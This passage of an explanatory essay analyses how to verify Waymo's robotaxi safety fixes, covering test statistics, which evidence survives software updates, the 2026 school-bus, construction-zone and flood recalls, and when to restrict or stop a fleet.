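A single failure would raise the second requirement to about 47,000 encounters, or 16 weeks. So a company can find out within a week or two whether a remedy has had any effect, but needs months to show that the remedy has nearly eliminated the problem.

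Targeted tests are faster. If the August fault could arise in only one of every 50 encounters, the old software failed in one in 20 of those. Sixty clean encounters of that type would then reveal as much about the repair as 3,000 ordinary ones, and engineers can search the fleet's logs for such encounters. But these tests would not have uncovered the remote assistant's mistake, whereas checking ordinary encounters against the buses' own cameras can reveal failures with any cause.

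Peña's comparison with human drivers needs similar data. People break this law often. State school transport directors estimate 42 million violations a year across the country, according to Blad, and School Bus Fleet reports that Austin counted thousands in one school year, mostly by human drivers. But if Austin had 4,000 violations and Waymo's cars committed 20 of them, the cars would be better than people only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Waymo has not published the figures needed to check this. The law also requires every driver to stop, regardless of how many others fail to.

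### Which evidence survives an update

The August release invalidated evidence about school buses even though the feature that sent cars past them was not new. Engineers therefore need to trace everything a test result depended on, including the information received by the part of the software being tested, rather than only check whether they have edited that part. After a change to the prediction software, they might sort their evidence like this.

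| Evidence | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| Track tests of stopping distance | Yes, if the brakes, tyres and control software are the same |
| Tests of whether the cameras detect a stop arm | Yes, if the sensors and perception software are the same |
| Past encounters with school buses | Only as grounds for some initial confidence, because the car's response depends on its predictions |
| The list of hazards | Yes, but engineers must look for new conflicts between features |
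| Drills with remote assistants | Yes, unless the cars now ask for help in different situations |

This sorting is hard when one network does most of the driving, because retraining can change any of its behaviour. Engineers can still run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine the differences. If the versions choose different actions in 40 of 10,000 recorded bus encounters, people can watch all 40. This comparison could have exposed the August fault, provided the recordings included the situations that triggered it.

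Bishop and colleagues count miles driven before a change only if the change has not made the vehicle less safe. This condition also has to hold separately for each claim in the safety case. An update that prevented 10 minor collisions but caused 12 school bus violations would improve the crash record while making one of those claims false.

### Construction zones and floods

Waymo restricted freeway driving soon after two other problems appeared in 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix six times in April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles,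 and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

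The flooding recall began with a single event on 20 April, when an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, shows that the company that day restricted driving at times and places where such floods were more likely. These restrictions depend on predicting where water will collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

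Better sensors alone would not have solved these problems. The car detected the flood and kept going, and other cars recognised a school bus but drove past it. Waymo attributes the behaviour in the construction zones partly to a failure to recognise the works and partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

### When to restrict or stop a fleet

How much to restrict a fleet depends on how severe the harm could be, whether engineers know the cause, and whether they can keep the cars away from the danger.

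| Situation | Reasonable response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger arises in conditions that the company can predict | Exclude those conditions immediately | Flood restrictions, April 2026 |
| The danger is confined to one kind of road, and the cause is unclear | Keep off those roads until engineers find the cause and verify a remedy | Freeway restrictions, May 2026 |
| The same kind of failure returns after a remedy | Restrict again, and have outsiders check the evidence before lifting the restriction | California's freeway ban, November 2026 |
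| A severe danger could arise almost anywhere | Stop driverless operation | California's suspension of Cruise's permits, 2023 |

California rules also let local emergency officials temporarily close an area to automated vehicles, according to Sierra Daily News, and any already inside must leave. Such a closure might have reduced the trouble during the San Francisco blackout, if the cars could still get out.

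Restrictions also have drawbacks, since some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If its Austin fleet drove 100,000 miles a week during the hours the school district wanted it off the roads, human drivers covering the same distance would have about 0.3 more injury crashes a week. With 1.5 school bus violations a week, the suspension would reduce total injuries only if more than about one violation in five hurt somebody.

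That calculation supports Waymo's refusal to suspend service, but it relies on results from other cities, and the IIHS study found no advantage for Waymo in its small Austin sample. The calculation also counts a bruised passenger the same as a child run over while getting off a bus. A narrower restriction would have been better than a full suspension or no restriction at all. Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops at pick-up and drop-off times, at least from when its engineers found the fault until independent counts showed that the fix worked.

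The company and the regulator should agree in advance on what evidence would lift a restriction. California wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the state has not announced a number of tests or a pass mark. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Handling 300 unfamiliar construction zones without the specialists intervening would rule out failure rates above about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 zones a week could still drive into ten of them, so the state would have good reason to reopen a few freeways to a small number of cars first.
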